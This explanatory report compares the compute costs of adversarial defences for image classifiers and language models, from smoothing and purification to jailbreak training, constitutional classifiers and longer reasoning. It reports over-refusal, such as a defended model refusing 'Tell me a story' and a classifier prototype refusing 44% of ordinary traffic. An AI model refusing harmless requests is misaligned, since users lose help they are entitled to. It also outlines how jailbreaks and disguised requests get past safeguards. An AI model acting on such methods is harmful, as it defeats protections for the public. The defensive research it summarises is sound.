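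AdvXL saves compute when the network stays the same. Its ViT-B/16 took about a fifth of the compute that an earlier group had used for that type of network. The earlier model scored 53.5% under AutoAttack, and AdvXL's scored 52.5% under an easier attack. But no AdvXL run matched the 2023 record of 59.6% with less compute than the record holder had used. Of the runs in the table that passed 59.6%, the one with the least compute used 1.7 times as much as the record holder, and it was tested under the easier attack. The evidence that AdvXL makes it practical to train large models is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces the compute needed for a given level of robustness.

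Extra compute brings diminishing returns here too. The ViT-H/14 reached 69.8% accuracy under AutoAttack after its own final stage, and the ViT-g/14 used 60% more compute and scored 1.2 points higher.

Researchers trying to set records have every reason to put any compute they save back into training. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, kept all ten attack steps for their CIFAR-10 record. A company that only needs a small classifier with a fixed level of robustness can instead use LIET or Attack Rider to lower its bill. Nobody has published figures on what companies spend on adversarial training, so it isn't clear which pattern is more common.

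Outside organisations helped pay for AdvXL. The researchers thank Google's cloud research programmes and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, for computing support, and the funder Open Philanthropy for a gift. Anyone can download the two largest models from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* under a licence that allows commercial use.

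## Do other kinds of defence avoid the cost?

Other kinds of defence mostly move the computation elsewhere. Some let the developer train without attack steps, but the operator may then have to run the network anywhere from a few times to 100,000 times per query. Others calculate bounds on what an attack could do, which takes little computation but proves far fewer answers correct. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) calls adversarial training a proactive defence, because the work happens before anyone uses the model, and calls defences reactive if they work on each input as it arrives.

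### Randomised smoothing: a vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave this defence its standard form. The computer makes many copies of an image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Suppose the classifier gives that answer with probability *p*, and the noise has standard deviation σ. If *p* is above one half, no change to the image with an ℓ2 length below

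$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change which answer is most likely. Here Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a share *p* of a Gaussian distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.84, it is about 1, so *R* is about 0.5.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the attacker's version. The second cloud is the first shifted by δ, and the two still largely overlap. The share of votes for the original answer therefore can't fall below Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) − |δ|/σ), which stays above one half until |δ| reaches *R*. Because the proof assumes nothing about the network, it holds for networks of any size.

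Training a network for randomized smoothing takes about as much computation as ordinary training, because the developer adds noise to the training images, so that the network learns to recognise noisy pictures, but makes no adversarial examples. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, point out that this still requires changing the training and can lower accuracy on clean images. A developer can instead keep an existing classifier and use a pretrained diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy of an image before classifying it. However, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports better results from training the classifier to cope with the denoiser's mistakes.

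The expense comes at query time. Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the computer has to estimate it from the votes, and proving a large radius takes a lot of them. Even if every copy gets the same answer, these are the largest radii the computer can certify with a 0.1% chance of error:

| Noisy copies | Largest provable radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
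| 100,000 | 3.8σ |

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one consumer GPU. Certified accuracy, the share of images that the classifier gets right with a proof at the given radius, fell quickly as the radius grew:

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

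Smoothing gives a proof where adversarial training gives only a test result, but these radii are small compared with the limits used in adversarial training. Moving every value in a 224-by-224 colour photograph by 4/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

An operator who wants the vote without the proof can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, each ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%, but the classifier declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined 1% of the time. An attacker can also make the classifier decline by pushing the vote towards a tie.

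Several groups have tried to reduce the number of passes. One approach uses fewer copies for easy images than for ambiguous ones, but *RRISE* (2026) notes that this still requires noisy passes at query time. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reduces the number further by weakening the guarantee. Its baseline, smoothing with 2,000 passes per image, certified 70.1% of ImageNet answers at a radius of 0.14. Its own method, ProxC, certified 56.1% with 51 passes, 50 to choose the answer and one to decide whether to certify it.

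ProxC guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of all future inputs will get a certificate for an answer that an attack has changed. The guarantee does not apply to any particular image or class, so an attacker who can choose which images to submit could concentrate on the kinds where ProxC fails. Running full smoothing on every answer that ProxC rejects raises the share of certified answers to 72.4%, but it also raises the average number of passes to 829.

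Lin and colleagues replaced the noisy passes with a formula. Their method treats most of the network as linear near the image, calculates how noise would spread the class scores, and draws its votes from that spread. It ran up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing on small devices, including a Raspberry Pi 4. The confidence calculation accounts for chance in drawing the votes, but not for any error in the linear approximation. Lin and colleagues give a theoretical argument that the certificates are valid, but these certificates rest on more assumptions than those from ordinary smoothing.

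### Purification: cleaning the image first

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which cleans a classifier's input. It adds enough noise to drown out an adversarial change, but not so much that it destroys the object in the picture, then uses a pretrained diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. The classifier needs no retraining, and someone else has usually paid to train the diffusion model.

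With DiffPure, the operator has to do the extra computation instead. On a V100 GPU, classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it, about 190 times as long. At the higher noise level that Nie and colleagues used for ImageNet, classification took 276 times as long as without DiffPure. They concluded that the method was unsuitable for real-time tasks.

For a while, that seemed to buy a lot of robustness. Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same type without extra real images. DiffPure also seemed to handle several threat models at once. But Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, listed how the figure had fallen as the attacks improved:

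| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Treats the purifier as doing nothing on the backward pass | 81.4% |
| Nie and colleagues' main test | 71.3% |
| An improved attack from 2023 | 51.1% |
| Li and colleagues' attack: 200 steps, each averaging 20 gradients | 45.8% |

The first attack, a shortcut from Athalye and colleagues, relies on the cleaned image closely resembling the original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that diffusion purifiers noticeably alter even clean images, so the shortcut gives a poor gradient. A better test has to compute the gradient through the whole purification process. Li and colleagues' attack needs 4,000 gradients per image, each computed through 100 denoising steps, and they tested it on only 512 images.

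In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in earlier gradient code and a flaw in how researchers had measured success. Purification is random, so an image that is classified correctly once may fool the classifier the next time. A spammer, for example, can send the same image again. When Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of ten purifications failed, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 17.2%. A majority vote over ten purified copies raised it to 39.5%, still below the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model. The vote also requires the operator to purify every image ten times.

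The paper on MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, reported about 92% robust accuracy, but its gradient code omitted the only path from the input image to the loss. With that path restored, robust accuracy was below 5% when any failure counted and below 28% under a majority vote.

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits how different the image looks, instead of using the 8/255 limit. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with voting. This is weaker evidence against purification in particular, because the same attack reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0.8%. *TARO* (2026) also reported 0.0% accuracy for two standard purifiers under this attack, although its own purifier was more accurate.

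Purification can be made much faster. Li and colleagues replaced DiffPure's sampler, the procedure that removes the noise, with one that can take larger steps. Cutting the number of steps from 100 to one left robust accuracy almost unchanged, at about 41%, and lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 91.8%. Their method, ADBM, was on average 4.4 points more robust than DiffPure, but they had to train the diffusion model further on adversarial noise, which brings back some of the training computation.

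### Defences that adapt to each input

Purification belongs to a wider family of defences that run an optimisation or another iterative procedure at query time, changing either the image or the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine of them on CIFAR-10. Six of the results, all at 8/255, show how little the extra computation bought:

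| What the defence does at each query | Inference time | Reported robust accuracy | Re-tested | Same model without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves an equation inside an extra layer | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Shifts the image to meet a hand-written goal | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Shifts the image using a hand-written goal and random noise | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Cleans the image with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
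| Adjusts the image using a second network and other images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adjusts the image using a second network | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Four of the nine defences made an already robust model weaker. The generative model produced the only large gain, but it started from an undefended classifier and ended well below the robustness that adversarial training achieves. In most of these cases, the robustness came from adversarial training that someone had already carried out.

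The defence in the first row appeared to work because of how it was tested. Its developers ran AutoAttack on the original model, then tested the defended model on the resulting images. AutoAttack returns the unaltered photograph when it fails to fool a model, so most of those images contained no attack. When Croce and colleagues instead altered every image to raise the original model's loss as far as possible, the apparent gain disappeared.

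In *Diversifying Counterattacks*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose a more recent defence of this kind. It protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by taking gradient steps that move each incoming image away from where an attacker may have put it. They report 24.6% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 3.7% for the best of six versions of CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial examples. The defence needs no extra training, but every query needs several extra forward and backward passes. Given how the earlier defences fared, it needs an independent test with attacks designed for it before an operator relies on it.

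### Certified training and verification

Exact verifiers determine whether any allowed change to an image can alter the network's answer, which is an NP-complete problem. According to Cohen and colleagues, no exact method had worked by 2019 on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the numbers a network's units produce for one image). Bound-based verifiers are faster because they may fail to certify an answer even when no attack exists.

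The simplest version uses interval bounds. For every unit in the network, the computer keeps the lowest and highest values that an attack could produce. If one input to a unit lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus three times the second must lie between −0.1 and 0.9. For a whole layer with weights *W* and offsets *b*, the centre *c* and half-width *r* of the intervals become

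$$c' = Wc + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

A ReLU then replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. If, after the last layer, the lowest possible score for the chosen class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed change to the input can alter the network's answer.

Computing the intervals takes two multiplications per layer, where an ordinary forward pass takes one. In certified training, the developer trains the network on the worst scores that the intervals allow, so training needs no attack steps. The forward and backward passes each take about twice as much computation as in ordinary training, and the total rises to about three times as much if the developer also trains on the unaltered images. Ten-step adversarial training takes nearly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

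Interval bounds are loose because they don't account for how units depend on one another. If two units both hold the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but the interval calculation puts it between −1 and 1. This slack builds up from layer to layer. Training can reduce it only by favouring networks whose bounds stay narrow, and those networks can represent less.

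Developers of a different bound-based training method from 2018 similarly reported that many of the network's weights typically became exactly zero. Cohen and colleagues applied smoothing to the same small type of network and proved more answers than that method did at all but the smallest radii.

Certificates that need little computation now exist for ImageNet. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite a 2023 verification method with 35.0% certified accuracy using one forward pass, while smoothing with 2,000 passes reached 56.1% at a radius of 0.14. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough. An operator who cares mainly about computation might accept the lower accuracy, but verification also requires access to the network's parameters, and new kinds of layer often require changes to the method. Zargarbashi and colleagues still describe verification as typically limited to smaller models with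 known architectures.

### When does the cost per query overtake the cost of training?

Ten attack steps take 20 forward-pass units for each training image. Training on 100 million images therefore adds 2 billion units, and a defence that makes *q* forward passes per query reaches the same total after 2 billion/*q* queries:

| Defence | Passes per query | Queries to reach 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
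| Smoothing with a certificate, 2019 settings | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Smoothing with a certificate, 2026 settings | 2,000 | 1 million |
| ProxC with full smoothing as a fallback | 829 | 2.4 million |
| DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | about 190, judging by running time | 10.5 million |
| Smoothing without a certificate | 100 | 20 million |
| ProxC alone | 51 | 39 million |

A self-driving taxi's camera that records 30 frames a second would reach 20,000 queries in 11 minutes. Even with ProxC alone, one camera would reach the break-even point after about 15 days of continuous recording, and a fleet of a thousand taxis would reach it in about 22 minutes. For a product that runs all day, building the defence in during training takes far less computation than running one on every query.

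Longer training raises the break-even point. A CIFAR-10 run of 100 epochs uses 5 million images, so its attack steps take 100 million units, equivalent to 1,000 certified queries at the 2019 settings. The record-setting run by Bartoldson and colleagues used 500 million images, equivalent to 100,000 queries. Adversarial training can also increase the compute per query if the developer needs a larger network to reach the desired robustness, which raises the break-even point further.

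These comparisons of computation are between defences that protect against different things. Adversarial training doesn't provide a proof of robustness, however much computation it uses. DiffPure is less robust than the best adversarially trained networks, even when it handles few queries.

### When paying per query is still the better choice

A laboratory that classifies 50 microscope slides a day would take 400 days to reach 20,000 queries. If a two-minute wait per slide is acceptable, smoothing could save it from paying for a long adversarial training run. As the operator, the laboratory pays for the computing time and can recover the money from whoever orders the test.

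Some operators can't train the model, so adversarial training isn't an option for them. Smoothing needs only the model's answers, so a company can apply it to a classifier it reaches through a provider's paid interface. Each noisy copy is a separate request, so a company using 2,000 copies may have to pay for 2,000 requests to get one certified answer. The provider saves the cost of adversarial training and may earn more from the extra requests. Smoothing also requires the classifier to classify noisy inputs accurately, which its provider may not have trained it to do.

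An operator may also need a certificate for each decision, for example to satisfy a safety rule. Proofs computed in advance for a test set don't cover images that arrive later. The operator can limit the computation by certifying only the decisions that matter most. If one query in a thousand gets 100,000 passes and the rest get 100, the average is about 200. When the vote is too close to certify an answer, either the operator pays a person to check the image or the user goes without an answer.

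## What does defending a large language model cost?

Adversarial training adds very little to the compute needed to build a large language model, because developers apply it only in a short final stage of training. Defences that run on every query can add more. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that its safeguard classifiers added 23.7% to the compute per query. Their 2026 replacement probably adds around 1%. Having the model reason for longer as a defence can multiply the compute per query many times over. Several of these defences also make a model refuse some harmless requests or answer them less well.

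### Why attacks on text take so long to find

Defences for large language models mostly target jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request its developer trained it to refuse. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can only swap one token for another, whereas a pixel can be adjusted slightly along the gradient. With a list of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to fill 20 positions, and an attack program has to run the model on many candidates to find one that works.

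*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that a full search for one jailbreak can take hundreds of thousands of passes through the model. R2D2, an earlier defence, trains on jailbreaks found by a shorter version of this search, which takes 2,570 passes per example, compared with 20 for a ten-step attack on an image.

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search for adversarial text by attacking embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model converts tokens into before processing them. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, so ten ordinary attack steps are enough. The altered embeddings usually don't match any real text, but they push the model towards a harmful answer, and training then makes a refusal more likely. One version, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model helpful. Another, CAPO, instead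 penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Examples per batch | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Seconds per update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Passes in the whole run | 165.6 million | 234,000 | 553,000 |

An R2D2 update takes 490 times as long, but its batches are four times as large, so the difference per example is about 120-fold, close to the 128-fold difference in passes. Over a whole run, R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes as CAPO and about 700 times as many as CAT, partly because it trains for more updates.

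Training on altered embeddings protected the models against attacks in real text. One automated jailbreak method succeeded 40% of the time against a model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against a similar model trained with CAT. Fine-tuning with CAPO but without attacks gave no extra robustness, so the improvement came from training on the attacks. These results come from only 40 harmful requests per model, because Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the compute to run the text attacks on more.

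Adversarial training with ten attack steps is about ten times slower than ordinary fine-tuning. A version with one step produced models that were similarly robust but slightly less helpful.

### Attacking the layers inside the model

A related method, latent adversarial training, alters the activations between a model's layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) attacked the embeddings and four layers of two Llama models. By their count, their method took nine times as many passes as plain refusal training, in which a developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. R2D2 took 6,558 times as many as refusal training.

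Latent adversarial training needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. A likely reason is that R2D2's search can test many candidates at once, while each gradient step in latent adversarial training depends on the one before it.

On Llama3-8B, the most effective of six attacks succeeded 48.8% of the time before training. Plain refusal training reduced this to 13.5%, and latent adversarial training to 6.8%. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

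The ninefold overhead applies only to a short final stage of training, though it is similar in size to the overhead for image classifiers. Sheshadri and colleagues finished every training run in under 12 hours, and all except the R2D2 runs used a single GPU. Even R2D2 takes little compute compared with pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. If each pass covers 200 tokens, R2D2's run on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. That is around 1% of Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate for training Llama 7B, and CAT's run takes less than 0.01%.

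### Why embedding attacks protect against text attacks

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation. They studied a simplified transformer that reads *N* solved examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. An attacker can shift the last *M* examples by up to ρ each. During training, the attack instead shifts the embeddings by up to ε. Fu and Wang proved that the trained model's error under attack, *R*, satisfies

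$$R\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{\big(1+M\rho^{2}/N^{2}\big)\sum_i\sigma_i^{4}}{\sigma_{\min}^{4}+\epsilon^{4}}\right)+O(1)$$

The singular values σ measure how much the embedding step stretches its input in different directions. A larger ε increases the denominator and lowers the bound, so training against stronger embedding attacks helps against attacks on the input itself. If the smallest σ is 1, the first term at ε = 1 is half its value at ε = 0, and at ε = 2 it is one seventeenth of that value.

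That calculation holds the σ values fixed, although training can change them too. The result gives only an upper limit on the error, part of which doesn't shrink as ε grows. To make the proof possible, Fu and Wang replaced the real training objective with a simpler one that is never smaller. The theory shows how robustness can carry over from embeddings to inputs, but it can't be used to predict how robust a particular chatbot will be.

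Experiments applying CAT to six models show how much this training can reduce helpfulness. Training took between 6 and 17 minutes per model. The researchers then measured how often a standard search attack succeeded. They measured helpfulness by win rate, which is how often another model judged the answers better than those of an older reference model.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Win rate before | Win rate after |
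|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% |

The theory suggests keeping the σ values close together, so Fu and Wang added a penalty for spreading them out. The penalty raised Vicuna's win rate to 65.1% and Mistral's to 29.1%, but lowered Llama-3.1's to 29.7%. It also made training 9% to 36% slower. For a model like Mistral, a quarter of an hour of GPU time is trivial compared with much worse answers for every user.

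Common benchmarks can miss this damage. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that developers often run knowledge tests without the formatting that marks a conversation, and a model may refuse far more often with that formatting than without it. The R2D2 model had reasonable test scores but refused the request "Tell me a story".

### Attack and defence as models grow

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compares how much attackers and defenders gain from extra compute. It tests Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tasks involve classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam, because success is easy to define for such tasks. The paper also measures how often the Qwen2.5 models refuse harmful requests.

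Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, one attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Howe and colleagues ran adversarial training in rounds. In each round they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that the total was higher.

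Howe and colleagues then calculated how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time as the defender trains for longer. At every model size, doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. If, for example, the attacker's requirement grew with the square root of the defender's compute, a defender who used four times as much compute would only force the attacker to use twice as much.

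This compares growth rates, not total compute. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models could take more compute to attack than to defend. That would require the trend to continue well beyond the 12 billion parameters of their largest Pythia model. Their defender also trained on attacks found by search, and embedding and latent methods, which take less compute, might improve the defender's position.

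How well a defence works also depends on whether attackers do what the defender expects. Robustness carried over only partly when the attack text appeared in a different part of the prompt, and hardly at all in one position. Larger models were more robust to small changes of this kind.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that attacks on the larger models took more compute but weren't correspondingly less likely to succeed.

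### Classifiers that check every conversation

A provider that hosts a model can use separate classifiers to check its inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which aims to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used language models to generate training examples from it. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer token by token and can stop it partway through.

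Testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak for the first prototype, meaning one method that would unlock detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. But the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic paid the testers $95,000 in total, a cost that figures for compute per query leave out.

The 23.7% overhead is for a later version with smaller classifiers and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, this version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues didn't measure the overhead directly but estimated it from the cost of each input and output token,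 assuming efficient software.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed the defence in several stages to reduce the compute it needed. It first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the prompt. This caught attacks that looked harmless when the prompt or the answer was read alone, but took 50% more compute. It then added a smaller classifier that screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones, about 10% of the total, to the larger classifier.

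The largest reduction in compute came from replacing that smaller classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of activations the guarded model already produces. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 FLOPs per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier.

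| System | Compute relative to the earlier classifiers | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is relative to the earlier classifiers, not to the guarded model. If those classifiers added 23.7%, the final system adds about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the earlier classifiers in the table weren't identical to the ones from 2025, and the guarded models also differed.

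Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. The new design explains little of that improvement, since their version of the earlier system refused only 0.073% of queries. The cascade of two classifiers refused fewer queries than the final system.

The evidence that the final system is the most robust is also thin. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. They would have found about two at the cascade's rate and about four at the earlier system's rate, so luck could account for much of the difference. The evidence for the large reduction in compute is much stronger.

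An attacker who disguises a request to get past the classifiers may receive a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues took the disguises from two attacks on the earlier classifiers and applied them to difficult science questions. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with the other.

### Reasoning for longer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a provider can let them write more. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested longer reasoning as a defence on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without any adversarial training for the tasks. In many tests with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic problems containing misleading instructions, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

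More reasoning helped much less with harmful requests, because an attacker could often find a wording that the model's rules didn't clearly forbid, and reasoning can't settle a question that the rules leave open. Human testers did need more attempts for each success, averaging 11.0 at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The average was about 16 at all three levels in between, so the gain wasn't steady.

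Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment with 12 openly available models. When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 tokens to 16,000, the share of instructions planted in its input that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Its success at keeping a secret rose from about 60% to 80%, but refusals of harmful requests barely changed.

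The benefit of longer reasoning depends on hiding that reasoning. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for forbidden content, one model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit on reasoning length rose. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to reveal something harmful. If each token has a 0.01% chance of doing so, 100 tokens carry a risk of about 1% and 16,000 carry a risk of about 80%. The harm depends on the attacker's aim, because a leaked password does damage wherever it appears, while a planted instruction may do none if the final answer ignores it.

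McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) found in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that, for models that also take images as input, extra reasoning helped mainly when adversarial training had already made the model somewhat robust. A provider therefore can't count on replacing training compute with reasoning compute.

Reasoning also makes models better at ordinary tasks, so only the reasoning that a provider wouldn't otherwise have used counts as defence overhead.

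### What customers of a hosted model pay

The provider runs the classifiers centrally, so customers don't have to build or operate anything, but they may pay higher prices. Anthropic wrote in *next generation constitutional classifiers* that the 23.7% overhead of the 2025 classifiers made its models "more expensive to use". If a provider passed on the whole overhead, $1.00 of computing would cost the customer $1.24 with those classifiers and about $1.01 with the new ones. Whether providers pass it on depends on their incentives. If they did, everyone who uses the model would share the charge, including customers whose work has nothing to do with weapons.

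Classifiers don't have to add much delay, because they can check an answer while the model is still writing it. Reasoning delays the answer by one second for 100 tokens and by 2 minutes 40 seconds for 16,000, if the model generates 100 tokens per second. If the provider charges $10 per million reasoning tokens, 100 tokens cost a tenth of a cent and 16,000 cost 16 cents.

Wrong refusals affect some customers more than others. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million queries, some of them correct, and most people will never notice. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms were more common on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemistry teacher may therefore have far more harmless questions refused than the average customer, and paying for more compute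 won't necessarily get them answered.

### What changes when the weights are released

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer's classifiers don't protect it. An honest company that uses the model has to run its own classifiers, and a malicious user can run the model without any.

Protection from adversarial training stays in the model's parameters, at least at first. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly suppresses harmful abilities without removing them, so someone with the weights may be able to restore those abilities with more training. In their own experiments, latent adversarial training made it harder for a model to relearn dangerous knowledge that they had tried to remove, though an attacker could still succeed.

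An attacker who has the weights can also alter the embeddings directly, which a hosted service normally prevents. Zaremba and colleagues found that such attacks nearly always succeed if nothing limits their size. The attacker can also decide how long the model reasons and read all of its reasoning, which removes the secrecy that makes longer reasoning useful as a defence.

An honest company can read the model's activations, which most customers of a hosted model cannot, so it can run a probe with almost no extra compute. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier alongside a 27-billion-parameter model would add about 15% to the compute per token. Either way, the company needs examples of harmful and harmless conversations to train on, and people to test the result. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final 2026 system alone.

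## Who pays when each developer defends its own model?

When every developer defends its own model, each pays for its own training run and tests. For a small image classifier, one robust training run costs a few thousand dollars at late-2026 prices, and finding good settings and testing the result can cost more than the run itself. People who buy no compute are also affected. Users of a defended model get more wrong answers, phone owners may supply some of the computation, and bystanders bear the risk if a developer skips the defence.

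### The price of a training run

Bartoldson and colleagues equate 10³⁰ FLOPs with 3,000 years of work for 25,000 H100 GPUs, which implies about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second for each GPU. At that speed, a run of 10²¹ FLOPs takes about 660 GPU-hours, or three and a half days on eight GPUs. A real run probably takes longer, because that speed is for matrix arithmetic alone, and a run at half the speed would cost twice as much.

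GPU rental prices depend on how a developer buys. In mid-October, customers of specialist cloud firms were paying $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year contracts at $2.35 in March 2026. Amazon Web Services charges $5.97 for reserved capacity, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

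| Way of renting an H100 | Price per GPU-hour | Price of 10²¹ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $1,550 |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $1,810 |
| Median advertised rate, October 2026 | $3.53 | $2,330 |
| AWS reservation, October 2026 | $5.97 | $3,940 |

With a ninefold overhead, about $1,600 of the $1,810 pays for the defence. For that money, the scaling law predicts about 73% robust accuracy on pictures 32 pixels wide, against one threat model. Photographs 224 pixels wide have 49 times as many pixels, so using the same network on them would raise the bill to about $89,000. Networks for large photographs usually cost less than this because they shrink the image in their first layers.

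The price of one run also leaves out the search for good settings. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 230 runs to fit their scaling laws. By their own compute rule, those runs took about 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, more than five times as much as their best model, which would cost roughly $13,700 at $2.74 an hour. Other developers can reuse the results for CIFAR-10, but a company with medical scans or satellite pictures can't assume that the same settings are best for its data.

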